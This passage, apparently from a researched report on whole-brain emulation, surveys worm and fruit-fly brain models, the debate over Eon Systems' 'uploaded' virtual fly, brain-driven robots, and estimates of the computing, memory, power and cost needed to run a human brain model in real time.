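Scientists would still have reason to build a brain model after AGI arrived. Schons sees emulations as a way to study how brains compute, because researchers could change any part of the model and watch what happened, which they can't do in a living person. Schons hopes emulations might also help explain how the firing of neurons relates to personality and consciousness. Trained AI could not replace an emulation in this research, because its inner workings differ from a brain's. But scientists would seldom need a robot, because they could connect the model to a virtual body, which would be cheaper and make experiments easier to repeat.

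Schons suggests that medical researchers could run some experiments, for example in mental health, on a model before trying them in living subjects. The model would need more detail than one that controls a robot, because drugs such as antidepressants and sedatives act on particular molecules, which a network of point neurons doesn't include. A virtual body would usually be enough here too.

Schons first became interested in emulation as a way to make advanced AI safer by giving it human patterns of thought, but is now less certain that this would work because AI is developing so fast. A related idea is to copy trusted people to oversee AI, but djbinder thinks the copies would arrive too late and cost too much. An inaccurate copy might also behave like a drunk or insane person.

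Of the reasons to emulate a brain, preserving a person best fits a humanoid robot, since someone whose brain ran on a computer might well want a body in the physical world. It is also the most demanding, because the emulation must reproduce a particular individual. The scan would destroy the brain, and small errors in the simulated rules of plasticity could change the person's character much as long-term drug use can. At $40,000 an hour, running one person continuously would cost about $350 million a year.

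On another Metaculus question, 52 forecasters estimated how many people would be uploaded in the busiest five-year period if someone emulates a whole human brain by 2100. Their median was about 75,000, with a range of 302 to 15.7 million. At $350 million a year each, running 75,000 people continuously would cost about $26 trillion a year, so uploading that many would probably require a much lower price. Rahnev's remark about billionaires suggests that a few hundred very rich customers might be enough to pay for the first machines. They would be buying a longer life, so a cheaper robot running on trained AI would not be a substitute.

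## What brain models can do when connected to a body

Many scientists who build brain models want to give them bodies, because what an animal does next depends on what it senses as it moves. They have been trying this with models of small animals' brains for more than twenty years, mostly in virtual bodies. Their results are the closest existing evidence of how a simulated human brain might control a humanoid.

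### Why the worm is still unsolved

Researchers published the wiring of *C. elegans*, pieced together from five worms, in 1986. A 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk recounts the attempts to turn it into a working model. Niebur and Erdös made a biophysical model of the worm's crawling in 1991. Teams in Oregon and Japan published more ambitious plans in the late 1990s, but neither project got going. In 2004 a group at Hiroshima University released a virtual worm that reacted to pokes on its head and did little else. The group knew the wiring but not the neurons' electrical properties, so it used machine learning to find values that made the virtual worm respond to pokes as a real worm does.

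Several later worm models took the same shortcut, although many different sets of values can fit the same behaviour.

A scattered group of academics started OpenWorm in 2011 to simulate a complete worm. Its 2018 overview, *OpenWorm*, describes software for building networks of worm neurons and a virtual body that moves through fluid or gel. According to Asterisk, OpenWorm then made little progress towards a realistic whole brain because it lacked data. David Dalrymple, who ran a parallel project at MIT, planned to use light to activate neurons in living worms many thousands of times and record the results. In 2011 Dalrymple wrote that it would be extremely surprising if the problem were still unsolved in 2020, but abandoned the project in 2012. The forecast failed at least partly because nobody did the work.

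The most detailed simulated worm with both a brain and a body is probably BAAIWorm, which Lei Ma and colleagues published in December 2024. Lifeboat's *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* (2025) reprints part of their account. The team built and connected 136 model neurons using data they had collected on the neurons' shapes, ion channels, electrical responses and wiring. The network had the right structure but not realistic activity, so they adjusted it until the activity looked right. In a soft virtual body, the model zigzags towards an attractive target much as a real worm does.

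The model includes 136 of the worm's 302 neurons (45%), the ones that earlier studies had linked to sensing and crawling. That is too few to meet Zanichelli and colleagues' minimal standard for an emulation, although each model neuron is much more detailed than the standard requires.

The Asterisk essay attributes the long delay to timing. For decades, the only way to measure a neuron's electrical properties was to attach a tiny electrode to it by hand, and researchers can do this for only about three neurons at once. Microscopes and fluorescent proteins good enough to film a whole worm brain arrived only between about 2013 and 2015, when the early projects were already losing momentum. The essay proposes filming thousands of worms, because the same neuron can differ from one animal to the next, and using software to search for equations that fit the recordings. This is the author's own research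 programme, so the author has a stake in being optimistic about it.

This account fits the view that money is the main limit, because nobody paid for enough measurements. People who think neuroscience is the limit can point to the signals outside synapses and the difficulty of tracking neurons in a crawling worm. The two sides disagree about whether the missing measurements can be obtained, and only a well-funded attempt would settle that.

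Researchers couldn't avoid the problem by skipping the worm and starting with larger brains. Light penetrates only about 750 microns into tissue, so the author thinks researchers can film only worms, larval zebrafish and flies whole. Any method for predicting a neuron's behaviour from its structure will need testing on these animals first.

### A fly brain that predicts feeding and grooming

The fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, and its brain models have nevertheless made more successful predictions. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, asked how much of a fly's behaviour they could predict from wiring and very little else. They modelled 127,400 neurons, all with the same two equations:

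*dv/dt = (g − (v − v₀)) / T*

*dg/dt = −g / τ*

Here *v* is a neuron's voltage, *v₀* is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and *g* is the input from other neurons. The voltage drifts towards the level set by the input over about 20 milliseconds (*T*), and the input fades over about 5 milliseconds (*τ*). When a neuron fires, the input to each neuron it connects to changes 1.8 milliseconds later. That input rises by 0.275 millivolts per synapse if the firing neuron is excitatory and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. A neuron that reaches −45 millivolts fires, returns to its resting voltage and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds.

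With these numbers, a single synapse raises a neuron's voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts, so roughly 160 excitatory synapses must act at once to make a resting neuron fire.

Very little of this comes from measurements of individual cells. According to Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), only the connections and the number of contacts come from the map. Software predicted from the images whether each neuron excites or inhibits others, and the model gives every neuron the same threshold and timing. The 0.275 was the only number Shiu and colleagues were free to adjust.

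Shiu and colleagues first tested the model on feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats through, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the network and MN9 fired in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one run out of 100, so the response depended on the fly's actual wiring.

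In a broader test, researchers predicted which of 106 types of neuron from the feeding region would make MN9 fire, then activated each type with light in living flies.

| | Real flies extended the proboscis | Real flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted that they would | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted that they would not | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 neuron types, or 95%. But most types don't affect the proboscis, so predicting "no" every time would have scored 87%. The model found 10 of the 14 types that do affect it, which is a fairer measure. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% agreed with the experiments, or 84% without these 106.

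The model predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e suppresses feeding, but too weakly to overcome a strong taste of sugar. Experiments on living flies confirmed both predictions. Researchers had previously thought that these neurons attracted flies to food.

Shiu and colleagues also tested grooming. Activating 147 touch-sensing neurons in the model's antennae excited the same chain of neurons that earlier experiments had found in flies, ending at the descending neurons that make a fly clean its antennae. Descending neurons carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Two groups of touch neurons connect directly to one relay neuron in this chain, with 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the group with 103 would strongly excite the relay neuron, although synapse counts alone suggest that both would. Recordings from flies matched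 this prediction.

Every neuron in the model is silent until something activates it, so an inhibitory neuron often has nothing to inhibit. The model missed a cell type called Phantom, which probably triggers feeding by switching off another inhibitor. It also missed a cell type that seems to rely on neuropeptides. The model has no internal state, so it cannot distinguish a hungry fly from a full one.

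### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and eats. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced on X that the company had "uploaded a fruit fly". Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how the virtual fly worked.

Shiu and colleagues built the brain model. The body is NeuroMechFly, a published virtual fly with 87 joints and a shape taken from an X-ray scan of a real fly. It moves in MuJoCo, a program that calculates forces and contacts.

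When virtual dust gathers on the fly's antennae, the interface activates the touch-sensing neurons that respond to dust in a real fly. The brain model then calculates 15 milliseconds of activity. Next the interface checks a few descending neurons, and if the ones linked to grooming are firing, it signals a controller to start cleaning. MuJoCo moves the body for 15 milliseconds, the fly's sensory input changes, and the cycle repeats. Eating works in much the same way, with taste neurons as the input and MN9 as the output. For walking, one type of descending neuron sets the speed and two types steer.

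| Part of the virtual fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Connections and numbers of synapses | Wiring map |
| Whether each neuron excites or inhibits | Software's prediction from the images |
| Thresholds and timing | One set of values for all neurons |
| Which neurons respond to taste or dust | Earlier experiments on flies |
| How strongly an event drives those neurons, and how strongly descending neurons steer the body | Eon's choices, made by hand |
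| Leg movements in walking | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Vision | Separate trained model, with little effect on behaviour |

Eon fed the output of Lappalainen and colleagues' vision model into the brain model but calls the result "somewhat decorative", because it did not substantially change what the fly did. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) adds that the glowing neurons on the right of the video show this vision model, so the most impressive-looking brain activity on screen had little effect on the fly's behavior.

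### Was it an upload?

Critics objected mainly to the word "uploaded". Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that Eon could have replaced the brain model with a short script (if dusty, groom; if there is sugar, eat; otherwise, walk) and the video would have looked much the same. The brain model gives an instruction such as "go forward", and a controller that can already walk coordinates the six legs.

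This is a fair point about the video, but it gives the brain model slightly too little credit. Shiu and colleagues' shuffling test suggests that Eon's fly would not eat if its wiring were scrambled, so the wiring helps select the behaviour. But the video doesn't show this, and in its account Eon does not report running the same test with the body attached.

Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, thinks a capable body can hide a bad brain model. The body's controllers smooth out badly timed signals, so even random noise could look like walking. Carboncopies would judge a fly emulation by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, including the activity that tracks which way the fly is facing. It is developing its own testing challenge for brain emulations, so it has an interest in strict standards.

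In 2026, neuroscientists connected a model of a worm's brain to a virtual fly's body to show that realistic movement doesn't prove a brain model is accurate. They fed readings from 148 sensors in the fly into the model's 82 *C. elegans* sensory neurons, matching them at random. They trained a neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs, using recordings of real flies as the target. The virtual fly walked very realistically, although worms have no legs and the researchers learned nothing about either animal from the model. The trained network was responsible for the walking, and the team thought a randomly connected network would have served just as well as the worm's wiring.

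Andregg also claimed 91% behavioural accuracy for the virtual fly, according to Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026). The same percentage of Shiu and colleagues' predictions agreed with experiments, but they measured this before the model had a body, so the figure doesn't show how closely Eon's fly behaves like a real one. Alexander Bates, a Harvard neurobiologist who co-wrote the Shiu paper, said such a large claim needed a detailed account of the whole method.

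Andregg defends the word "upload" by saying that uploading comes in degrees. The brain model does quite well by the minimal standard of Zanichelli and colleagues, since it covers nearly all the neurons, uses a real connectome and runs on the timescale of spikes. It falls short on cell types because it gives every neuron the same electrical properties.

Eon claims much less in its technical post than in its announcement. It says that the system lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger, and that the interface uses only a few of more than a thousand descending neurons. It also warns that the 15-millisecond cycle may be too slow for some behaviours, and that the fly does not prove that structure alone is enough to reproduce an animal's full behaviour. Eon had not yet connected escape behaviour to the body, although the brain model does respond to a looming object.

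The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported in March 2026 that Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain next, within two years. A mouse has about 560 times as many neurons as Eon's fly model. In M2's *Flies In The Machine*, co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross says the team is still collecting the wiring data and recordings it needs.

Others expect a mouse map to take longer. The McGovern Institute cites an estimate of another 10 to 15 years, and even Schons, who is optimistic, expects it to take about five. Eon could fill the gaps with statistical guesses about which neurons connect, but its model would then lack an accurate connectome. Eon would also need to know which neurons to read out. For the fly, it had decades of experiments linking particular descending neurons to particular actions.

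### Adding the nerve cord

Eon needed trained controllers partly because the map behind its brain model stops at the neck. In a real fly, about 20,000 neurons in the nerve cord help turn the brain's signals into movement. Two maps published in 2026 include both the brain and the cord.

The larger one is the male fly map, which Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published in September in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* calls it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. Berg, Beckett and colleagues sort its neurons into 11,691 types, with about 14 neurons per type on average. Testing one neuron of each type would take about a fourteenth as many experiments as testing every neuron.

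Within days, programmers had connected the male map to video games and trained it to play Doom and Super Mario 64, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the source code of several such projects and found that most do not show a full loop from sensing to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber demo, for example, said that the demo had learned one track, did not work on others and hardly used its visual input. These projects have the same weakness as the worm with fly legs, because the skill can come from training around the connectome.

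Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, mapped the brain and nerve cord of a female fly to study what controls its body. For every pair of neurons, they calculated how much of a steady signal fed into one would reach the other, weighting each connection by its share of the receiving neuron's synapses. They found that the neurons controlling muscles, glands and organs are usually influenced most by sensory neurons in the same part of the body. The motor neurons of the throat, for instance, respond mostly to sensors in the throat. Weaker long-range connections link these local loops and seem to coordinate them into behaviours such as walking or escaping.

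Rachel Wilson, one of the researchers, says in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* that "most actions are probably driven by these local loops". The evidence is still indirect, because it comes from wiring rather than recordings. The calculation doesn't separate excitation from inhibition, and the researchers have identified the neurons on both sides of only 18% of the map's synapses. Wilson also says it is an open question whether humans work the same way.

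If the finding holds, Eon's design is a little more lifelike than its critics allow, because a real fly's brain also seems to send fairly general commands to lower circuits that handle much of the detail. But those lower circuits are neurons with their own feedback, and Eon replaced them with controllers trained to produce movements that look right. A real fly's brain also receives signals from the nerve cord. Bates and colleagues count about 1,300 neurons running from the brain to the cord and 1,800 running from the cord to the brain. Eon's account describes inputs for taste, smell, touch and vision, but none for the position of the legs.

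### Brain models in physical robots

Few brain models have controlled physical robots. In 2014 Timothy Busbice, an engineer involved with OpenWorm, put a simple model of the C. elegans worm's neural wiring into a small Lego robot on wheels. A distance sensor stood in for the worm's nose, and the model's signals to the muscles drove the wheels. The robot stopped and backed away when it came close to a wall, although nobody had programmed that rule directly. But Busbice had chosen which sensor would stand for which neuron, and backing away from a wall is a simple task for a wheeled robot.

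*Innate Orientating Behavior of a Multi-Legged Robot* (2024) describes a similar project with a legged robot. The researchers simulated the worm's 302 neurons, including its sensory and motor neurons, and combined them with a model of the robot's movement so that the worm's circuits could steer the robot. The worm crawls by bending its body and has no circuits for legs, so the engineers had to design a way to turn the circuits' output into steps.

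The Human Brain Project, a large European research programme that ran from 2013 to 2023, built the Neurorobotics Platform, which let researchers connect a network of spiking neurons to a robot in a virtual world. Researchers could write the functions that translate sensor readings into spikes and spikes into motor commands. In an early demonstration, a network of a few neurons drove a wheeled robot towards a red screen. The platform made these functions easier to build and compare, but researchers still had to decide what the translation should be.

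In 2021, Abadía and colleagues reported in *Science Robotics* that a network of spiking neurons modelled on the cerebellum, a brain region that helps to fine-tune movement, could control the arm of a Baxter robot, which has a torso and two arms. The network learned to correct its movements by changing its synapses, and it kept working despite varying delays in the signals to and from the arm. This is probably the closest existing precedent for a humanoid with a simulated brain. However, the researchers designed the network for this task from general knowledge of the cerebellum rather than copying an individual's wiring, and other software set the path for the arm to follow.

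Spaun, a brain model that Chris Eliasmith's group published in 2012, had 2.5 million spiking neurons. It read digits through a virtual eye, performed eight simple tasks such as copying and counting, and wrote its answers with a simulated arm. Its designers worked out from theory what each group of neurons should compute, so it was a simulation rather than an emulation.

None of these robots used a model of a complete brain to control a body like the animal's own. The models based on real neural wiring were tiny and did simple things, while the more skilful ones got their abilities from design or training.

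### The choice of interface

The builders of a humanoid would have to decide at what level of control to connect the brain model. They could copy Eon and read out general commands, such as an intention to walk to the kitchen, and leave balance and footsteps to the robot's existing policy. Engineers could probably do this soon after a human brain model existed, and the main cost would be recording enough of the model's activity to learn what its intentions look like. The simulated brain would choose where to go, but the robot would be only as agile as today's robots.

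In 2012, Hochberg and colleagues reported that two people with paralysis had reached for and grasped objects with a robotic arm, using signals from a small patch of electrodes in the part of the brain that plans movement. The patch recorded only a tiny fraction of the neurons involved, so the result is good evidence that a brain can control a robot through a narrow connection. But these were living brains that could adapt to the arm, whereas most of today's brain models have fixed synapses.

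Alternatively, the interface could pass the brain model's commands to individual muscles. The robot might then move with something like human skill, but its builders would need a model of the spinal cord, a way to convert muscle commands into joint movements, and the feedback that muscles, joints and skin normally send to the brain. Nobody has done this faithfully, even for a fly. Eon suggests recording descending neurons and behaviour together to learn how the neurons' activity translates into behaviour, which would be expensive and slow in flies. It would be much harder in humans, because researchers can't activate chosen types of neuron with light and watch what the person does.

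If the brain model can't learn, the interface has to do all the adapting. Engineers know how to train an interface, and the worm brain model that walked on fly legs shows how well this could work. But a good enough interface would make the robot perform well with any brain model, even a useless one. Builders could check for this by scrambling the model's wiring, training a new interface from scratch, and comparing the two robots. If the robot with the scrambled model cleared the table just as well, the simulated brain would be contributing nothing. The test would cost little compared with the brain model, and would be more informative on tasks the interface had not practised, such as following an unusual instruction or remembering where someone left a cup.

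A brain model must also run in real time to control a physical robot, but not to control a virtual fly. Eon's virtual world can pause if the brain model takes longer than 15 milliseconds to calculate 15 milliseconds of activity.

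## The computing and power needed to run a human brain model

The size of the computer needed to run a human brain model in real time depends mostly on the number of synapses, because a human brain has thousands of them for every neuron.

### Counting the operations

A brain model moves forward in small steps, usually of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 steps for each second of activity. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the load for a moderately detailed model, in which each neuron has five connected compartments and each synapse briefly strengthens or weakens with use. Updating one such synapse takes about 8 arithmetic operations per step, and they assume 170 trillion synapses:

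*170 trillion synapses × 10,000 steps a second × 8 operations ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second*

The 86 billion neurons add only about 2% to this, even though each takes some 345 operations per step. The total is 14 exaflops (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second), about eight times the speed of the American supercomputer El Capitan. The synapse count may also be too low. Schons's figures imply 260 to 520 trillion synapses, which would multiply the load by 1.5 to 3.

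Simplifying the neurons can cut at most that 2%. Skipping idle synapses cuts far more. Neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second, so more than 99.9% of synapse updates process no spike. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating in one step how far its state has faded since the last spike. Each update takes about 100 operations instead of 8, but happens about once a second instead of 10,000 times, so the work on synapses falls 800-fold.

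Once the program skips idle synapses, the neurons make up most of the load, so simplifying them reduces it. The table gives the load at one spike per second and the number of H100s (Nvidia AI chips) that could do the arithmetic. In the last row, synapses work as they do in Shiu and colleagues' fly model, where each arriving spike adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's input.

| Model | Every synapse updated at every step | Synapses updated only when a spike arrives |
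|---|---|---|
| Five-compartment neurons | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ (209,000 chips) | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ (4,800 chips) |
| Point neurons, same synapses | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ (about 200,000 chips) | 2 × 10¹⁶ (300 chips) |
| Point neurons, fixed synapses | Nothing to update between spikes | 0.7–4 × 10¹⁵ (10–60 chips) |

Real programs would save less than this. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, djbinder allows for a saving of only 10- to 50-fold on the whole detailed model, because tracking the spikes also takes computation. Zanichelli and colleagues add that the saving can shrink in densely connected networks whose neurons fire often.

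The chip counts are based on 67 trillion operations a second for each H100. The chip's advertised speed for AI is about 15 times higher, but that speed comes from circuits that multiply dense blocks of numbers, and a brain model's connections are too sparse and scattered to use them. This weakens the 2025 report's comparison with xAI's Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s with a theoretical speed of over 100 exaflops. Zanichelli and colleagues consider a human emulation within reach of such systems, but on the circuits a brain model can use, those chips would reach about 7 exaflops, or 13 if they stored numbers at half the usual precision. Colossus could run the detailed model in real time only by skipping idle synapses.

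### Memory and the links between chips

Even the simplest model in the table has to store its wiring. djbinder estimates that this takes about 100 bits per synapse, to record which neurons the synapse joins, where, and how strongly. For 170 trillion synapses, that is about 2 petabytes (2 million gigabytes). An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing the wiring alone would take about 26,000 H100s, although 60 could do the arithmetic.

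A running model also has to store each synapse's changing state. The detailed model uses about 16 bytes per synapse, or 2.7 petabytes in total, and adding the records needed for long-term plasticity roughly doubles that. The usual estimate of 3 to 5 petabytes comes from this sum. Holding that much data would take 37,500 to 62,500 H100s, at 80 gigabytes each.

djbinder's estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 chips is lower because it assumes that programmers can compress the data. Half-precision numbers bring the total to about 3.5 petabytes, which gives the figure of 40,000 after some rounding down. The central estimate of 20,000 chips corresponds to about 2 petabytes, and the lowest, 10,000, to about 1 petabyte. Both depend on deleting the weakest synapses, possibly up to 90% of them, and nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after that. Deleting weak synapses seems especially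 risky in a robot, because learning might have strengthened some of them later. For a robot that learns, 40,000 chips is probably the safer figure.

Reading the data fast enough is harder than storing it. A program that updated every synapse at every step would have to read 27 billion gigabytes a second. An H100 reads about 3,000 gigabytes a second, so this would take about 9 million chips, over 40 times as many as are needed for the arithmetic.

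Skipping idle synapses cuts memory reads to what about 3,600 chips could handle at full speed. But each spike reaches synapses scattered across memory, and chips read scattered data at only 10 to 30% of their top speed, so the job would take more like 12,000 to 36,000 chips. At three spikes a second, it would take three times as many. djbinder concludes that memory size sets the number of chips once the program skips idle synapses. That seems safe only if neurons fire fairly rarely or if deleting synapses works, since deletion would reduce both the memory needed and the amount of reading.

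The chips also have to exchange spikes. If the model is split across 20,000 chips, each one simulates about 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds of each 100-microsecond step to update them. That leaves about 89 microseconds for reading synapses and sending messages, and every chip must finish before the next step can begin.

In the whole-brain model described in *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the average message was 357 bytes long. Supercomputer links approach full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes, so sending each message separately would use about 4% of a link's capacity. A spike takes time to travel along an axon, 76 time steps on average in this model, so the program can hold spikes back and send many together, or send them early. This made the simulation 59 to 262% faster than it was with standard message-passing software.

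Faster chips alone won't solve the problem. Over the past few decades, the peak arithmetic speed of computer hardware has grown roughly 3-fold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for the speed of reading memory and 1.4-fold for the speed of links between chips. Engineers call this gap the memory wall.

### The largest simulations so far

The largest runs match the human brain in number of neurons, but those with a reported speed were far slower than real time.

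| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses per neuron | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compass, on an IBM Blue Gene/Q supercomputer | 65 billion | about 250 | 388 |
| Fudan University, 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | about 560 | 65 to 120 |
| Macaque visual cortex, 32 GPUs | 4.1 million | about 5,900 | about 15 |
| CerebroSim, 18,432 nodes of LineShine | 86 billion | about 1,200 | Not reported |

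*Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes Compass as software that imitated a huge array of IBM's brain-inspired TrueNorth chips. Its survey of earlier work also includes a 2019 model of a cat-sized cerebellum, with 1 billion neurons, that ran in real time on a Japanese supercomputer. The cerebellum is unusually regular, which makes a model of it easier to divide among processors.

Schons reports that the Fudan team's simulation, published in 2024, covered about five minutes of brain activity and ran at 1/120 of real time, so it would have taken about ten hours. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), an earlier account of the project, gives 65 seconds of computing for each second of activity when the neurons fire seven times a second. Schons blames the slow speed on the links between the GPUs, which sat idle while they waited for spikes from one another. The team guessed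 the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, and the model had far too few synapses per neuron.

Size is only part of the difficulty. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025), Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues simulated patches of the macaque visual cortex with a natural density of synapses. Their model has fewer neurons than each chip would handle in the 20,000-chip estimate, yet 32 older GPUs took about 15 seconds to simulate one second of its activity.

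Golosio and colleagues also project that their software could run 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on JUPITER, a German supercomputer. Their largest actual simulation had 230 million neurons and ran on 1,024 GPUs of an Italian machine, whose rules prevented a bigger one. Futurism's *Computer Brain* incorrectly reported in January 2026 that the team had demonstrated the projected size. The projection is based on tests in which a few chips built their share of a much larger network without simulating any activity. By the team's figures, 100 trillion synapses is somewhat under a third of the number in the human cortex.

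Simulating neurons in more detail takes a large computer even for a small brain. A 2025 simulation of the mouse cortex, described in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic*, had nearly 10 million biophysically detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. According to Feng and colleagues, it used 145,728 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, and a human brain has about 9,000 times as many neurons as the simulation.

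CerebroSim (September 2026) is the most recent simulation at human scale. Feng and colleagues simulated 86 billion point neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the Chinese supercomputer LineShine, at 24.4 petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop). That is about 1% of the roughly 2,200-petaflop combined peak of the nodes they used, which is consistent with memory and communication limiting the speed.

To save memory, they avoided storing the synapses. The wiring is random within limits set by MRI data, so each time a neuron fires, the program can recreate the same synapses for it from a random-number formula. In a smaller test, this and a more compact index cut memory use by 78%. According to Golosio and colleagues, the Fudan simulation did not store individual synapses either.

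An emulation could not use this method, because no such formula can regenerate a real connectome's particular connections, and a brain that learns keeps changing them. Feng and colleagues left plasticity out because they thought the biological evidence was too weak to set its parameters across the whole brain. The Fudan and LineShine runs are good evidence that computers can handle 86 billion simple neurons and their spikes, but much weaker evidence that they can store and update a real brain's synapses, which would take most of the memory.

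### Power

An H100 draws about 700 watts under full load. The 20,000 chips in the central estimate would draw about 14 megawatts, and servers, networking and cooling would probably raise the total to 20 or 25 megawatts. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the chips alone would use about 700,000 times as much power.

A full-size humanoid carries a battery of roughly 2 kilowatt-hours. It would run those chips for about half a second.

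Neuromorphic machines, whose chips imitate spiking neurons directly in their circuits, use much less power than GPUs. They compute mostly when spikes arrive, which avoids much of the data traffic that slows GPUs. One of the largest, Intel's Hala Point at Sandia National Laboratories, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and draws at most 2.6 kilowatts.

Seventy-five Hala Points would have as many neurons as a human brain. But Hala Point has only about 110 synapses per neuron, so matching 170 trillion synapses would take about 1,300 of them, drawing some 3.5 megawatts. That is a quarter of the GPU figure but still far more than a robot could carry. The detailed model might not suit neuromorphic chips, because its five-compartment neurons change continuously and need updating even when they aren't firing.

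### Controlling the robot from a data centre

The brain model would therefore have to run in a data centre and control the robot over a network. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a data centre 500 kilometres away adds about 5 milliseconds to a round trip. A wireless link adds more delay, often 10 to 30 milliseconds, and the amount varies.

Some of this delay might do no harm, because it would replace the delay in human nerves. A touch signal from the foot takes tens of milliseconds to reach the brain. A robot's wiring would carry the signal to the transmitter almost instantly, so even with the network delay it could reach the brain model about when a human brain would receive it. This works less well for the eyes and balance organs, which are close to the brain and have little nerve delay to replace.

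Other processes could not wait for a distant computer:

- The motor controllers in each joint typically adjust force hundreds or thousands of times a second.
- When a cup starts to slip, the fingers have to tighten at once.
- In people, a reflex that keeps vision steady as the head moves takes about 10 milliseconds. A robot could stabilise its cameras on board instead.
- Spinal reflexes, such as the one that resists a sudden stretch of an arm muscle, take about 30 milliseconds. A good connection might just manage that, but a brief dropout would make the robot miss the response.

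A person takes longer to recover from a push, so the brain model could help with that. The robot would still need its own balance controller in case the connection failed. The cerebellum model that controlled a Baxter robot's arm in 2021 coped with varying delays, but it could learn and did not have to keep the robot standing.

An on-board model of the spinal cord could take over the fast reflexes, since the cord handles many of them in people. The cord has about 13.5 million neurons, so modeling it with the same detail and density of synapses as the brain model would take only three to six H100s. Those chips would draw 2 to 4 kilowatts, enough on their own to empty the robot's battery within an hour. A cord made of point neurons with fixed synapses would need about 300 gigabytes of memory and less than a trillion operations a second, which a small on-board computer could supply. That version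 could not learn, though, and an ordinary trained policy might be easier to build.

### What the computer would cost

At about $30,000 each, 20,000 H100s would cost $600 million, the same as Zanichelli and colleagues' figure for a typical supercomputer. Networking and buildings would add to that.

Renting the chips costs more over time than buying them. The estimate of $40,000 an hour is the price of renting 20,000 cloud chips at $2 an hour each. An owner who ran the chips nonstop for five years would pay about $14,000 an hour for them, plus $1,400 to $2,500 an hour for electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Forecasters on Metaculus put the first emulation at about $7,620 an hour, but their range includes both the renting and owning costs.

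Several robots might share the same chips if their synapses were completely fixed. One copy of the wiring could then be used for more than one brain model, each with its own activity, and djbinder thinks the hardware could run at up to about five times real time. At that speed, five robots could share the chips, and each would cost about $8,000 an hour at the rental price. Robots that learned would soon have different synapses, so each would need its own 20,000 chips.

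None of these prices includes fitting the model to recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues consider that cost too variable to estimate.

### Where money stops being enough

At the level of detail these estimates assume, the main limit on the computer is its cost. Enough chips exist, and $600 million is within the budgets of up to $1 billion that Sandberg's forecast allowed for. Existing supercomputers also have about enough fast memory. El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes, and JUPITER has about 2.3 petabytes (23,536 processors with 96 gigabytes each, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026)).

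Real-time speed is less certain, since nobody has come close to it at human scale. But the main techniques are known, and the software is still at an early stage. Zanichelli and colleagues note that most computational neuroscientists still work on one GPU or a small cluster, while AI companies have spent a decade learning to train models across many chips. More funding could probably pay for the missing engineering, but that work may take longer than buying the hardware because links between chips are improving slowly.

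Simulating a brain with five-compartment neurons would cost about the same as simulating one with point neurons, because memory for the synapses sets the number of chips in both cases. At about 40 compartments per neuron, 20,000 chips would need the whole 0.1-millisecond time step to do the arithmetic, and adding more detail would raise the cost. Some models might need hundreds of compartments per neuron. At 500, the brain would take about 230,000 H100s, which would cost about $7 billion and draw 160 megawatts. xAI planned to expand Colossus to nearly that size, so a rich enough funder could still buy that many chips.

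Simulating individual molecules would take 10⁴³ operations a second, according to Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. Tracking only how protein complexes are distributed inside each neuron would still take 10³⁰, and the H100s needed for that would draw more than a million times as much electricity as the world generates. Neither is possible at any budget without a completely different kind of computer. Models that include less of the chemistry inside cells would need more computing than the five-compartment model but less than these two. Nobody knows how much of that chemistry a brain model needs, so computing could still turn out to be a technical limit.

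Putting the brain model inside the robot is a technical problem whatever the model's level of detail. To run the 20,000-chip model on 100 watts of battery power, hardware would have to become about 140,000 times more energy-efficient. If efficiency doubled every two years, that would take about 34 years.

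## Whether robot bodies are held back by price or by skill

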